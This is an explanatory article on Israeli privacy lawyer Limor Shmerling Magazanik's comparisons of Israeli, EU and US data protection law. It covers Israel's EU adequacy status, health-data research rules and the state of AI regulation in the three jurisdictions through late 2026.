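# Limor Shmerling Magazanik on Israeli, European and American rules for data and AI

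## Her career and her comparison of privacy law in Israel, the EU and the United States

Limor Shmerling Magazanik is an Israeli lawyer who works on privacy and data governance. She spent a decade at Israel's Privacy Protection Authority, the data protection regulator inside the Ministry of Justice. As its director of licensing and inspection, she was responsible for enforcing data protection law for every private and public body in the country, according to her Israel Tech Policy Institute profile, *Limor Shmerling Magazanik*. She also enforced the law on credit data, testified before parliamentary committees and represented the authority in joint enforcement work with foreign regulators.

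She holds professional certificates in European and American privacy law. From 2018 to 2022 she ran the Israel Tech Policy Institute (ITPI), a Tel Aviv think tank founded as the Israeli chapter of the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank in Washington. She then joined the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that issues non-binding standards on privacy and AI. Her most recent dated listing there is from May 2025, when the Privacy Symposium, a conference in Venice, introduced her as a senior policy analyst for privacy, data governance and digital security. Its speaker page, *Limor Shmerling Magazanik*, lists her work as cooperation between privacy regulators, health data governance, and applying OECD best practices on AI, data access and digital security.

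She has published few comparisons of her own, all on privacy and health data. The main ones are a 2019 interview, a survey of eight countries that she edited in 2021, and a 2023 paper with Luke Schwartz, a researcher at Duke University. She has also spoken on the subject, but only the notices are available for two relevant talks. The Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Roundtable with Limor Shmerling Magazanik hosted by Goodwin* (2022) announced a comparison of Israeli technology policy with other national approaches. IAPP's speaker listing, *Limor Shmerling Magazanik*, gives the title of a talk in Tel Aviv in December 2022, "U.S. Privacy: Mythical creature or real beast?" Her profile also lists three posts in Hebrew, on an institute conference, facial recognition in law enforcement, and amending Israel's statistics ordinance. No text of hers on the adopted EU AI Act is known in either language,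 and her opinion of it cannot be inferred from her views on privacy law.

### The laws in question

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It covers nearly every organisation that handles personal data, including foreign companies that sell to people in the EU or track their behaviour there. An organisation needs a legal basis from a fixed list before it may process anyone's data. People can demand a copy of the data about them and, in certain circumstances, have it erased or take it to a competitor. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

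The GDPR also restricts sending personal data out of the EU. The easiest route is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough to receive it without extra safeguards. Israel has one. For a country without one, the sender usually has to sign standard contracts with the recipient and check whether local law would undermine them.

The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a few practices, places its main duties on high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, and imposes much lighter duties on the rest. The Act can apply to a system that uses no personal data, but a hiring tool that reads CVs must also comply with EU data protection law. The alternative to a general AI law is sectoral regulation, in which each field's existing regulator oversees AI. For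 example, a banking supervisor deals with automated lending and a health ministry with diagnostic software.

Privacy law can be general or sectoral too, and this is where her comparison of Israel with the United States begins.

### The 2019 interview

Shmerling Magazanik named three differences between Israeli and American privacy law in *The Israel Tech Policy Institute*, a Future of Privacy Forum interview she gave in spring 2019, shortly before an Israeli general election. Israel had passed a national privacy law in 1981, while the United States had no comprehensive one. Israel recognised privacy as a human right in what she called its founding documents. A single Israeli authority had jurisdiction over companies, non-profit organisations and government bodies, while American law was divided among state statutes and separate agencies.

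*Health Sector Innovation Through Data Sharing* (Shmerling Magazanik and Schwartz, 2023) notes that the right to privacy is in Article 7 of the Basic Law: Human Dignity and Liberty. That law dates from 1992, more than forty years after the state's founding, so "founding documents" is a loose description.

In September 2026 a single Israeli regulator, the Privacy Protection Authority, dealt with a public body and its private contractor in the same decision. It fined the municipality of Beit Shemesh 64,000 shekels after a fault left residents' welfare data accessible through the city's website. *עיריית בית שמש נקנסה בעקבות חשיפת מידע של 4,600 תושבים*, by סילון (2026) in the Israeli business daily Globes, puts the number of residents at 4,600. The authority ruled that the municipality had broken the privacy regulations and that the outside supplier running the faulty system counted as a "holder"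 of the database.

In the United States, the responsible agency depends on who holds the data. A hospital's record of a patient's heart rate falls under HIPAA, the federal health privacy statute enforced by the health department's civil rights office. The same reading from a consumer's smartwatch usually falls outside HIPAA, so responsibility passes to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. Shmerling Magazanik and Schwartz say the FTC has too little staff and money for the job.

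She also told the Future of Privacy Forum that the United States had no adequacy decision because it had no national privacy law. This seems too simple. When she spoke, the EU accepted transfers to American companies that had joined a scheme called Privacy Shield. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the scheme in 2020 because of American government surveillance and the lack of remedies against it, and a consumer privacy statute would not have met that objection.

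She said Israel had a general privacy law, which the United States lacked, but that it was old and had weaker legal tools than Europe's. By her account, parliament had last updated the law for digital rights in 1995, and Israel had no equivalent of the GDPR's "right to be forgotten" (the right to have data erased), its rules on data portability or its stronger enforcement powers.

While legislators in both countries deliberated, she wanted companies to adopt ethical codes of privacy practice stricter than the law. She thought this especially important in the United States, where the legal position was uncertain. A code may also carry legal weight there, because the FTC can treat a company's failure to follow its published code as a deceptive practice. But companies are not obliged to publish one, and those with the most to gain from weak rules have the least reason to do so. The support of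 more than 200 companies for ITPI and its parent is also relevant, although the two organisations say that supporters had no influence on their 2021 health survey.

By 2023 she and Schwartz were calling for the United States to pass comprehensive privacy legislation. They wrote that many big technology companies had exploited data from health apps and wearables without patients' consent, and that incentives alone might not be enough to build a good research database. This is compatible with her earlier advice, which offered codes as an interim measure, but in the later paper she and Schwartz put much less trust in what companies do voluntarily.

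She also contrasted Israel and the United States on credit data. At the regulator she had worked with Israel's credit bureaus and its central bank on privacy compliance, whereas in the United States, she said, the private sector had organised the bureaus before anyone gave privacy proper attention. That may be fair as history, but it leaves out the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, an early and detailed part of the American patchwork of privacy laws. This federal law gave Americans rights over their credit files eleven years before Israel had a privacy law.

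### What the February 2022 webinars added

Three years later, the Israeli government had taken up one of the gaps she had listed, the regulator's weak enforcement powers. It had approved a bill (then numbered Amendment 14, enacted in 2024 as Amendment 13) that mainly strengthened those powers and updated the law's definitions. The bill did not include a GDPR-style right to erasure or data portability, and the Ministry of Justice was still working on a further, broader bill. The Israel Tech Policy Institute (ITPI) responded with three online panels on how other countries handle the same questions. Shmerling Magazanik moderated, and the institute's programme, *Comparative Look at Models of Privacy Protection*, lists Rivki Dvash, a senior fellow there, as editor of the series. The panels' conclusions are known mainly from a written summary by Patel and Matheson, *Comparative Look at Models of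 Data Protection*, published by the Future of Privacy Forum. Most points in the summary are not attributed to a named speaker, and none are attributed to her.

The panel on legal bases dealt with the deepest difference between Israeli and European law. The GDPR has six legal bases: consent, contract, legal obligation, vital interests, public interest and legitimate interests. An online shop might use four of them, since it needs the customer's address to perform the contract, keeps invoices because tax law requires it, screens payments for fraud under legitimate interests, and sends a newsletter by consent. The summary stresses that no basis ranks above another, and calls legitimate interests complex and nuanced because the organisation must weigh its own interest against the rights and freedoms of the people concerned in each case.

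Israeli law rests mainly on consent. In its *Webinar Summary* of a May 2025 panel, written after Shmerling Magazanik had left, the Israel Tech Policy Institute called this model unique to Israel and said that it fits badly with processing too complex for an ordinary person to follow. "Unique" is probably an overstatement. According to Patel and Matheson, many international businesses build their compliance around consent because so many countries accept it, and Singapore had only recently added legitimate interests as an alternative. But the model does create a practical problem. An Israeli shop that wants to screen payments for fraud needs the customer's agreement to cover that purpose, or another statute or a legal defence to rely on. The customer then "agrees" to something the shop would have done anyway. Amendment 13 left the consent-based model in place.

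One speaker, the former state archivist Yaacov Lozowick, objected that Israel applies the same rules to current and archival data. He argued that scientific and historical interests should count for more once data are too old to reflect present reality. Consent works particularly badly for archives, because the people in old files may be dead or impossible to find.

The panel on enforcement brought together officials from the Israeli and French regulators, an American legislative analyst and a London lawyer. The sharpest contrast here is between European fines and the American consent decree. A European regulator can fine a company for a first breach, although according to the summary, national authorities calculate fines very differently and some cannot impose them alone. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices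 that it uses in privacy cases. Instead, it negotiates a consent decree, a settlement in which the company agrees to specific measures such as commissioning privacy audits, assessing risks or hiring privacy officers. A company that breaks the decree faces financial penalties. Facebook and Google were both under such decrees at the time.

American enforcement can still be severe. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier FTC order, more than any European privacy regulator had ever imposed. A decree also lets the agency supervise a company's internal practices for years, which a fine does not. But a first violation costs a company little, and the FTC has no duty to respond to complaints, so much of its enforcement depends on what its staff or Congress happen to notice.

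The GDPR contains no criminal sanctions. Some EU member states have added them, but prosecutors there rarely take the cases. Israel uses criminal enforcement against individuals, mainly to deter people who act on their own, according to the summary. Corporate officers are not personally liable under that mechanism.

The panel on class actions discussed privacy suits brought by the people affected. In Israel, a group can bring a privacy class action only if its members have a relationship with the defendant that the class action rules recognise, such as being customers of a business. Someone whose data leaks from a ministry, a charity or a company they never dealt with cannot use the procedure. Sebastião Barros Vale of the Future of Privacy Forum explained that a recent EU directive on collective redress lets people join a compensation claim after it has begun. European plaintiffs can also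 claim for non-material damage, though in 2022 courts disagreed on whether worry about a leak was enough. The Court of Justice has since held that fear of misuse can qualify if the claimant proves it, but that a breach of the GDPR alone cannot.

Two professors on this panel discussed how much private litigation a country should want. Assaf Hamdani of Tel Aviv University would allow privacy class actions only where public enforcement falls short and the particular violation merits one, because public enforcers don't work for a fee and can consider the wider effects of a case. Peter Swire of Georgia Tech proposed looking at three quantities: how likely a company is to have committed a violation, how likely anyone is to take action over it, and what the company would then pay, including lawyers' fees. Multiplying them gives a rough expected cost. If one violation in fifty leads to a claim, an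 award of a million shekels deters about as much as a fine of 20,000 shekels that is certain to be imposed. By the same arithmetic, large American awards could deter too much once claims become common. This suggests that Israel should set regulators' fines and access to class actions together, since each changes how much of the other the country needs.

The series closed with twenty minutes in Hebrew, divided between a summary of all three panels and a conversation between the two organisers, Shmerling Magazanik and Dvash. The conversation was the only part of the programme set aside for their own discussion. The Israel Tech Policy Institute's event page, *Third Webinar*, links to a recording. The English summary does not cover the conversation, so Shmerling Magazanik's view on which of the foreign models Israel should adopt is not in print.

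### Health data, consent and AI

In the 2019 interview, Shmerling Magazanik said she would next work on open data for AI development, especially the safe use of health data for research. Her most detailed comparisons come from that work, and they complicate the view that Israeli privacy law relies on consent.

She edited *Using Health Data for Research* (2021), an Israel Tech Policy Institute survey supported by Intel. It covers the rules on when researchers in Australia, England, Finland, France, India, Ireland, Israel and the United States may reuse medical records collected for treatment. All eight countries generally allow this with the patient's explicit consent, and all allow it without consent given safeguards such as ethical review and removal of identifying details. The countries differ in who decides. An American hospital's own review board can waive consent if the privacy risk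 is minimal and the research would otherwise be impracticable. In Ireland the researcher must convince a central committee that the public interest "significantly outweighs" the interest in asking patients. Finland set up an agency to handle requests, and waits fell from two years or more to under three months.

The countries also disagree about when data stop being personal. HIPAA stops protecting data once an organisation has removed 18 kinds of identifier, provided it knows of no way to re-identify anyone from what remains. France and Finland follow stricter European guidance. A developer could therefore train a model on a file that is unregulated in Boston but still counts as personal data in Helsinki.

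Shmerling Magazanik and Schwartz's 2023 paper describes a 2006 circular from Israel's health ministry that allows an ethics subcommittee to approve studies that only analyse existing records. They say that this approval in practice waives individual consent. Genetic research is an exception and requires each person's informed consent. Israel's general privacy law relies on consent, but an administrative circular lets researchers do without it in health, the field that interested her most for AI. Finland passed a statute for this purpose in 2019, which seems a firmer legal basis.

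One argument for relaxing consent requirements is that people who agree to share their records may differ from those who refuse, so a machine-learning model trained on the first group can serve the second badly. The point came up at a workshop that the OECD held with ITPI and Israel's health ministry in January 2021. Shmerling Magazanik drafted the workshop report, *Supporting Health Innovation with Fair Information Practice Principles* (2022), from the participants' contributions, so its contents are not simply her opinions. The report describes a growing view that taking part in low-risk data research is a moral obligation, but says that regulation must still protect autonomy and privacy.

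She made a similar point in a lecture to students at Duke. Samantha Littenberg, who attended, reports that Shmerling Magazanik spoke of a shift from a "right to opt out" to a "right to be included", because people left out of the data may miss the benefits. This is persuasive for groups that medical research has neglected. It is less persuasive as an argument against opt-outs in general, because inclusion is hard to distinguish from a duty if nobody may decline it.

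The 2023 paper advises the United States to look to Israel for inspiration. Israel's four health insurers, which also provide care, have kept electronic records for over twenty years, and every citizen has an identity number that links databases. The two largest, Clalit and Maccabi, cover roughly three quarters of the population. They long treated their records as private assets, so the health ministry built a national platform, Timna, where approved researchers can analyse linked data in a secure environment. The American databases in the paper are less useful for clinical research: the Medicare claims file mostly covers people over 65, and a national survey that samples 5,000 people a year is stripped of identifying details. Much of Israel's advantage comes from universal insurance and a national identity number, which no privacy statute would give the United States. She seems to have recognised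 the difficulty, since Littenberg records her saying that the American political structure would make foreign models hard to adopt.

The Israel Tech Policy Institute survey found that Israel, usually liberal about sending data abroad, had drafted regulations to keep health data in the country when researchers reuse them. European rules can also obstruct these projects, because under the GDPR even viewing a record remotely from another country counts as a transfer.

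## The EU's adequacy decision for Israel and the flow of data across borders

In her 2019 interview with the Future of Privacy Forum, Shmerling Magazanik called adequacy a significant difference between Israel and the United States. She said that Europe had recognised Israel's privacy regime in 2010 and that the recognition was "in full force" while the EU reviewed it against the GDPR. The recognition in fact came slightly later, in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 31 January 2011 pursuant to Directive 95/46/EC* (2011). It was in force when she spoke, as she said, and still is in December 2026.

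### What the decision covers

The Commission adopted the decision under the 1995 Data Protection Directive, the GDPR's predecessor. Under the GDPR, such decisions remain in force until the Commission amends or repeals them. The Israel decision covers personal data sent there electronically or processed by computer after arrival. It excludes data sent and kept only on paper, but that exclusion hardly matters for AI.

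The adequacy decision applies to Israel "as defined in accordance with international law", without prejudice to the status of the Golan Heights, Gaza and the West Bank, including East Jerusalem. The EU does not recognise these as Israeli territory. Sending data from Israel to a recipient anywhere outside it is an onward transfer, which needs its own justification. The Commission also made its finding conditional on assurances from Israeli regulators about how they interpret Israeli law.

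The test has become harder to meet since 2011. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case brought by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems, that a country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. It also held that the Commission must examine what the country's security services and police can do with the data, which the Commission had not done for Israel.

Under the GDPR, the Commission monitors adequacy decisions continuously, reports on them every four years, and can amend, suspend or repeal them. National regulators can also stop particular transfers. The 2011 decision on Israel limited that power to two narrow situations, one of which was an Israeli finding that the recipient had broken the rules, but the Commission removed the restriction in 2016. Only the Court of Justice can declare the decision invalid.

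### One set of patient records

Suppose a German hospital sends scans and patient records to a Tel Aviv AI company whose software looks for tumours. The company stores the files with an American cloud provider.

The GDPR governs the hospital. Adequacy lets it send the records without a special transfer contract. The IAPP (2011), an association of privacy professionals, gave health data processing as an example of work that the decision would make easier to send to Israel. But the hospital still needs a legal basis for using the records and one of the additional grounds that the GDPR requires for health data. It also needs a contract that limits what the company may do with the records.

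Once the records reach Tel Aviv, Israel's 1981 privacy law applies, along with 2023 regulations that protect data from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The regulations give the German patients rights that Israeli law did not generally give Israelis, including the right to have their data erased.

Two sets of rules apply when the company stores the data in America. Israel's 2001 regulations on sending data abroad require it to use one of several listed routes, and the most practical is a contract that binds the cloud provider to Israeli standards. Under the GDPR, the company also needs the hospital's permission to use the provider and must bind the provider to the company's own obligations. The provider may have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, but that framework covers transfers from Europe to American companies, so an Israeli exporter is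 safer with a contract.

If the Commission withdrew adequacy, the hospital and the company would have to sign the EU's standard contractual clauses. They would also have to assess whether Israeli surveillance law undermines the clauses and, if it does, add technical protection. Encryption protects stored files well when only the hospital holds the key, but the company's software could not look for tumours in files that stayed encrypted. The hospital could replace names with codes and keep the list that links them, although a detailed medical history may still identify someone. Moving the servers to Frankfurt would not help if engineers in Tel Aviv could open the files, because remote access counts as a transfer.

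German law would probably make this even harder. Since 2024, Section 393 of the Fifth Book of the Social Code has let hospitals use cloud services to process health data outside the EU and a few associated states only if the country has an adequacy decision. Without one, a contract might not be enough, and the company might have to do the work inside the EU.

### From the review to Amendment 13

Israel's adequacy status was less secure in 2019 than "in full force" suggests. Israel had sent the European Commission a report on its privacy law in June 2017. In March 2018 the Commission refused to release the report, saying that publication could damage trust between the two sides during the adequacy review. The Israel Democracy Institute (2019), a research institute in Jerusalem, warned that Europe might withdraw its recognition because Israeli law had fallen so far behind the GDPR.

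On 16 July 2020 the Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield in a second case involving Schrems, known as Schrems II. The case began with his complaint about Facebook's Irish subsidiary sending his data to its American parent. The Court found that American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary. It upheld standard contractual clauses, but required anyone using them to check the law of the destination country.

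The judgment meant that the Commission would now have to assess Israel's own surveillance law by the same standard, and that Israeli companies might lose a route for sending data to America. That month the Israel Tech Policy Institute, which Shmerling Magazanik then ran, held a Hebrew webinar called "Is Israel 'Adequate'". The institute's listing gives the subject as the judgment's effect on Israeli companies, but includes no speakers or conclusions.

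Transfers to the United States relied on Israel's 2001 regulations, which allow data to be sent to any country that receives data from the EU "under the same terms of acceptance". Israel thus in effect follows the EU's decisions about other countries. Israeli companies had used this rule to send data to members of Safe Harbor, Privacy Shield's predecessor, until the Court struck it down in 2015. Whether the rule also covered Privacy Shield was less clear. According to *Israeli Privacy Regulator Publishes Position Paper on Israeli Implications of Schrems II* (Ravia and Hammer, 2020), the Privacy Protection Authority kept silent and some companies took this for agreement. IAPP, however, reports that the authority had expressed reservations several times, because Privacy Shield gave Europeans protections that Israelis did not get.

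The authority settled the question on 29 September 2020 by announcing that companies could not rely on Privacy Shield. A European judgment about American surveillance had thus removed an argument available to them under Israeli law. The immediate effect was modest, since they could still use contracts, usually adapted from the EU's standard clauses.

Israel then changed its rules to keep its adequacy status. Dvash (2022), the senior fellow who had organised the institute's webinars with Shmerling Magazanik, described draft regulations in July 2022 that would bring several GDPR principles into Israeli law. The Ministry of Justice published a version for consultation that November and called adequacy "of broad economic significance to the Israeli economy". The regulations, which became law in May 2023, require companies to delete European data on request in certain cases, keep the data accurate,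 remove what they no longer need and tell people about the processing.

For a time, a German patient could have more rights against an Israeli company than an Israeli patient in the same database. Since January 2025, the regulations have also covered Israeli data held in a database with European data. Michael McGrath, the European commissioner responsible for data protection, describes the change more broadly in *Answer given by Mr McGrath on behalf of the European Commission* (2025), saying that Israel extended the safeguards to "domestically processed data". But the regulations still do not cover purely domestic databases.

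The European Commission finished its review on 15 January 2024 and kept the adequacy decisions for Israel and ten other countries and territories. According to the law firm Gornitzky, the Commission credited Israel's new regulations. The review also assessed government access to the data for the first time.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, thought the published reasoning was not detailed enough. Its chair, Talus (2024), in *EDPB letter to the European Commission on its review of its eleven adequacy decisions*, did not question the outcome but listed matters that the country reports should have described. For five of these, she named the countries whose reports left them out, and only Israel was named for all five. The Israeli report did not clearly describe who counts as responsible for data, what legal bases exist besides consent, when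 people's rights can be limited, what safeguards apply to automated decisions, or what international commitments Israel has made. There may have been little to describe about other legal bases, because Israeli law relies so heavily on consent. Talus considered the safeguards for automated decisions particularly important because of the growth of AI.

Parliament passed Amendment 13 on 5 August 2024, and it took effect on 14 August 2025. It lets the authority fine organisations, bans the processing of unlawfully collected data and requires many organisations that handle sensitive data to appoint a privacy officer. The government had first submitted a bill on enforcement powers in 2011, according to the Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Overview of Amendment No 13* (2024). In November 2026, טרבלסי counted 178 proceedings under the amendment against banks, health funds and local authorities (*שנה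 וחצי לתיקון 13*, 2026).

### The American position since 2019

Shmerling Magazanik's contrast with the United States is now out of date. On 10 July 2023 the Commission adopted an adequacy decision for companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. To prepare for the decision, President Biden had signed an executive order requiring intelligence agencies to collect only what is necessary and proportionate. The order also led to a new Data Protection Review Court, where Europeans can challenge surveillance.

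The Commission did this although Congress had still not passed a comprehensive privacy law. American adequacy remains narrower than Israel's because the framework covers only companies that join it and promise to follow its principles. Israeli recipients do not have to join a similar scheme.

The EU-US Data Privacy Framework may also be more fragile. The Commission's first review, in October 2024, found that the American authorities had set up the promised structures but, as JD Supra reports, it was too early to tell how well they worked. In January 2025 President Trump removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which helps supervise the framework. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the adequacy decision for the framework, arguing among other things that the new review court was not independent. He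 lost in September 2025 and appealed to the Court of Justice. A year later Rijo (2026), in *Explaining data adequacy*, still described the framework as strained.

### The case against Israel's adequacy

The civil liberties group Statewatch and ten other organisations asked the Commission in April 2024 to explain why it had kept Israel's adequacy status. In June 2025, seventeen groups wrote again in *Continued Lack of Response on Israel's Adequacy Status*.

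The groups' strongest legal argument is that there is no effective guarantee that Israeli intelligence cannot obtain the sensitive European data many Israeli companies hold, and no clear body to which a European could complain. Such data includes the locations of Waze users and the genetic data of MyHeritage customers. The 2023 regulations exempt uses needed for national security or law enforcement, "to the extent necessary and proportionate". Under Amendment 13 the army, the Mossad and the domestic security service, Shin Bet, mostly supervise themselves. The groups concede that there is no conclusive public evidence that the army's AI targeting systems use European data. But in Schrems II the Court looked at what the law allowed and whether people had a remedy, and did not require proof of actual misuse.

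Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler of the Israel Democracy Institute shares this concern. She told CTech, an Israeli business site, that unless Israel amended its privacy legislation and the law governing Shin Bet, someone would eventually challenge the decision in court and very likely win. A patient of the German hospital could start such a challenge by complaining to a German regulator, and the case could then reach the Court of Justice through a German court. No such challenge has succeeded.

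The objection about onward transfers concerns territory. Israel applies its privacy law in the settlements, so sending data there is not an export under Israeli law, but it is under the adequacy decision. The national police headquarters and the interior ministry are in East Jerusalem. The groups say that no effective mechanism keeps European data within the recognised borders, and that accepting Israeli law as a safeguard beyond them would amount to recognising Israeli rule there.

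They also argue that Israel's conduct of the war in Gaza rules out adequacy. The GDPR requires the Commission to consider a country's respect for the rule of law and human rights, so this is relevant. It is less clear how much a country's conduct in war should count when judging whether a hospital's files are safe with a private company. The groups also overstate a ruling by the International Court of Justice when they write that it found it plausible that Israel's actions were genocide. In January 2024 the court found only that some of the rights South Africa claimed for Palestinians were plausible. Its advisory opinion of July 2024 gives the groups firmer support, because the court held that the occupation is unlawful and that other states must not help to maintain it.

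The Commission had not answered either letter when Computer Weekly's *European Commission ignores calls to reassess Israel data adequacy* appeared in 2025. McGrath did reply for the Commission to members of the European Parliament, saying that the review had covered the wider institutional and legal system, that the Commission had negotiated stronger safeguards, and that it could still suspend or repeal the decision. A spokesperson told Computer Weekly that adequacy concerns data sent "by commercial entities to commercial entities". That does not address the point about the security agencies. The transfer in Schrems II was also between two companies, and the Court struck down the scheme because of what a government could do with the data afterwards.

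Israel does not seem to have replied publicly to the letters. Its case rests on its changes to the law since 2022 and on the proportionality condition in its security exemption.

### The position in late 2026

A new dispute has tested the Commission's reading. Israel now requires foreign aid organisations working with Palestinians to hand over staff CVs, passport copies, details of spouses and children, and lists of donors. In April, Talus (2026) asked the Commission in *Concerns on Israel's registration requirements imposed on NGOs* whether the adequacy decision covers these transfers and, if so, what it plans to do about them. If the decision covers only commercial transfers, the aid organisations need another ground for sending the data. Otherwise, the Commission has to explain how a demand for that much information is compatible with adequate protection.

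The Commission continues to treat Israel as a partner. Jeune (2026) reported in *Island's ability to safely exchange data discussed at European Commission meeting* that Israel and the United States both attended McGrath's round table on safe data flows in Brussels in November 2026.

By 2 December Israel's Ministry of Justice had published a draft Amendment 15 for public comment. Keeping adequacy is one of its main practical aims, according to IsraelInfo's *Право на забвение*. The draft adds legal bases close to the GDPR's, including contract and legitimate interests, so an Israeli shop could screen payments for fraud without asking for customers' consent. It also creates a right to erasure. NEWSru.co.il's *Минюст Израиля опубликовал проект закона о "праве быть забытым"* (2026) reports that organisations would have 30 days to answer a request, or up to 60 if they give reasons.

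Amendment 13 dealt with enforcement, one of the gaps Shmerling Magazanik listed in 2019. The new draft would add a right to erasure, which was also on her list, but not the right to data portability. The draft also does not let people object to fully automated decisions, one of the gaps that Talus identified. Neither press account mentions any new limit on the security agencies.

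## AI rules in Israel, the EU and the United States

Two documents link Shmerling Magazanik to the comparison of AI rules, and neither gives her own opinion. The first is the summary of a webinar on European data policy that she and Assaf Hamdani moderated in May 2021, a month after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The second is an OECD report that names her as one of its drafters, published in June 2024, two months before the Act came into force.

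### The 2021 webinar

Henriette Tielemans, a senior fellow at IAPP, described the draft AI Act at the webinar, which was mostly about a different proposal on sharing public-sector data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *ITPI Event Recap*. She called the draft Act groundbreaking and thought the Commission wanted to set standards beyond Europe, as it had with the GDPR. She pointed out that the draft listed examples of high-risk systems, such as software that decides who gets into a school, instead of defining the term, so that legislators could extend the list as technology changed. She expected the hardest negotiations to be over live facial recognition by police, which the draft banned with wide exceptions.

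She was right about the facial recognition dispute, and the final Act kept both the ban and its exceptions. The draft had no rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. ChatGPT appeared eighteen months after the webinar, and legislators added a chapter on these models during the negotiations.

Helena Koning of Mastercard complained that financial companies already had to follow several overlapping EU laws on the same data. Tielemans agreed that lawmakers worked separately and sometimes adopted conflicting definitions. She wanted the Commission to make its existing laws consistent before it proposed more.

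### The OECD report

The OECD's *AI, data governance and privacy* (2024) is about the same problem. Shmerling Magazanik was one of six OECD staff members who led the drafting, and Winston Maxwell, a French academic, was a major contributor. A committee of member governments approved the text, so no passage can be taken as her view.

The drafters took the five principles for trustworthy AI that the OECD adopted in 2019 and identified which privacy rules are relevant to each. The principles cover benefits to people and the planet, human rights (including fairness and privacy), transparency, security and safety, and accountability. Privacy law hardly touches environmental harm and job losses. It overlaps most with the human rights principle, where the drafters wanted close coordination on every aspect.

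Much of the trouble is that AI specialists and privacy regulators use words such as "fair" differently. AI specialists usually call a system fair if its results are not biased against particular groups. Privacy regulators also ask whether an organisation handled people's data openly and as they would reasonably expect. A hiring tool could be equally accurate for men and women but still be unfair in the regulators' sense if it used applicants' social media posts without telling them.

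Some of the conflicts are real, though. Reliable models usually need large and varied datasets, while privacy law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. The drafters also cite research in which protecting a model against manipulated inputs made it easier to identify people in the training data, as did some methods of explaining a model's decisions.

The OECD warned that small companies would struggle to work out how the EU's AI Act and GDPR fit together. It also described how the US Federal Trade Commission applies consumer protection law to AI. For example, the agency accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters more often in mainly Black and Asian areas. The OECD's other main American example was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The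 OECD paper does not discuss Israeli law, although Reuven Eidelman of Israel's Privacy Protection Authority co-chaired the expert group that advised on it.

The OECD recommended common guidance for both groups of specialists, more work on technologies that protect personal data during analysis, and closer alignment between human rights and privacy assessments. It took no position on whether a country should pass a general AI law, which is the main question for Israel.

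### The EU: one law for all sectors

Of the three, only the EU has a general AI law. The AI Act sorts systems into four tiers by what people use them for:

- **Banned practices.** These include social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, and emotion recognition at work or school except for medical or safety reasons.
- **High-risk systems.** Some are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Others are on a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring, access to public benefits and policing. A listed system can escape the tier if it does only a minor task, such as tidying up files, but not if it profiles people.
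- **Systems with transparency duties.** A chatbot must make clear that it is a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it.
- **Everything else.** A spam filter, for example, has almost no duties under the Act.

Most of the obligations apply to high-risk systems. The provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, must manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical records and design the system so that a person can oversee it. The deployer, which uses the system professionally, has fewer duties, such as following the instructions and monitoring the results.

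The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models because they have too many uses to be classified by use. Their providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. National authorities enforce most of the Act, but the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

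In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late.

### The United States: federal policy against state laws

Congress has passed laws on particular harms, such as a 2025 act that requires platforms to remove intimate deepfakes, but no general AI law. In August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed bills on consumer protection and on duties for developers and deployers. In the meantime, the FTC and other agencies apply older laws to AI.

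Binding AI rules therefore come mainly from the states. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Illinois bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell workers when they use it in decisions such as hiring. Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk systems in 2024, the closest American counterpart to the EU's approach, but later postponed its start date.

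The federal government has tried several times to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones and the FTC to issue a policy statement on AI, both by 11 March 2026. As the deadline approached, Utah, Oregon, Washington and Florida were advancing their own AI bills, according to *The Framework Newsletter 3.06.2026* (Settra, 2026). Republicans govern Utah and Florida, so the dispute doesn't simply follow party lines.

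Congress or a court can cancel a state law, but an executive order cannot. In March the administration asked Congress for uniform federal standards in seven areas, including child protection and intellectual property. *Alston & Bird Publishes April 2026 AI Quarterly Review* (2026) notes that the document making this request is not binding. A bill introduced about a week later would require developers of large language models to disclose how they train, test and monitor their models, but would not restrict what they build. In April the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Jay Obernolte put forward the American Leadership in AI Act, a package of AI measures that PYMNTS's *Bipartisan Pair of Lawmakers Introduce Omnibus AI Bill* (2026) describes as wide-ranging.

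The administration has meanwhile relied on voluntary promises. In September 2026 Trump signed an accord on the safe development of superintelligence with Meta, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Anthropic. It has no legal force and leaves most of the supervision to the companies, according to Ynet's *בלי חוקים ובלי קנסות* (2026). Developers in California still have binding duties under state law, though the federal government would like to remove many of them.

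### Israel: policy without a statute

Israel has no general AI law. Its official policy dates from December 2023, when the innovation minister endorsed a paper written with the Ministry of Justice. The paper, which draws on the OECD's AI principles, recommends regulating AI by sector, with non-binding tools and rules that vary with the risk.

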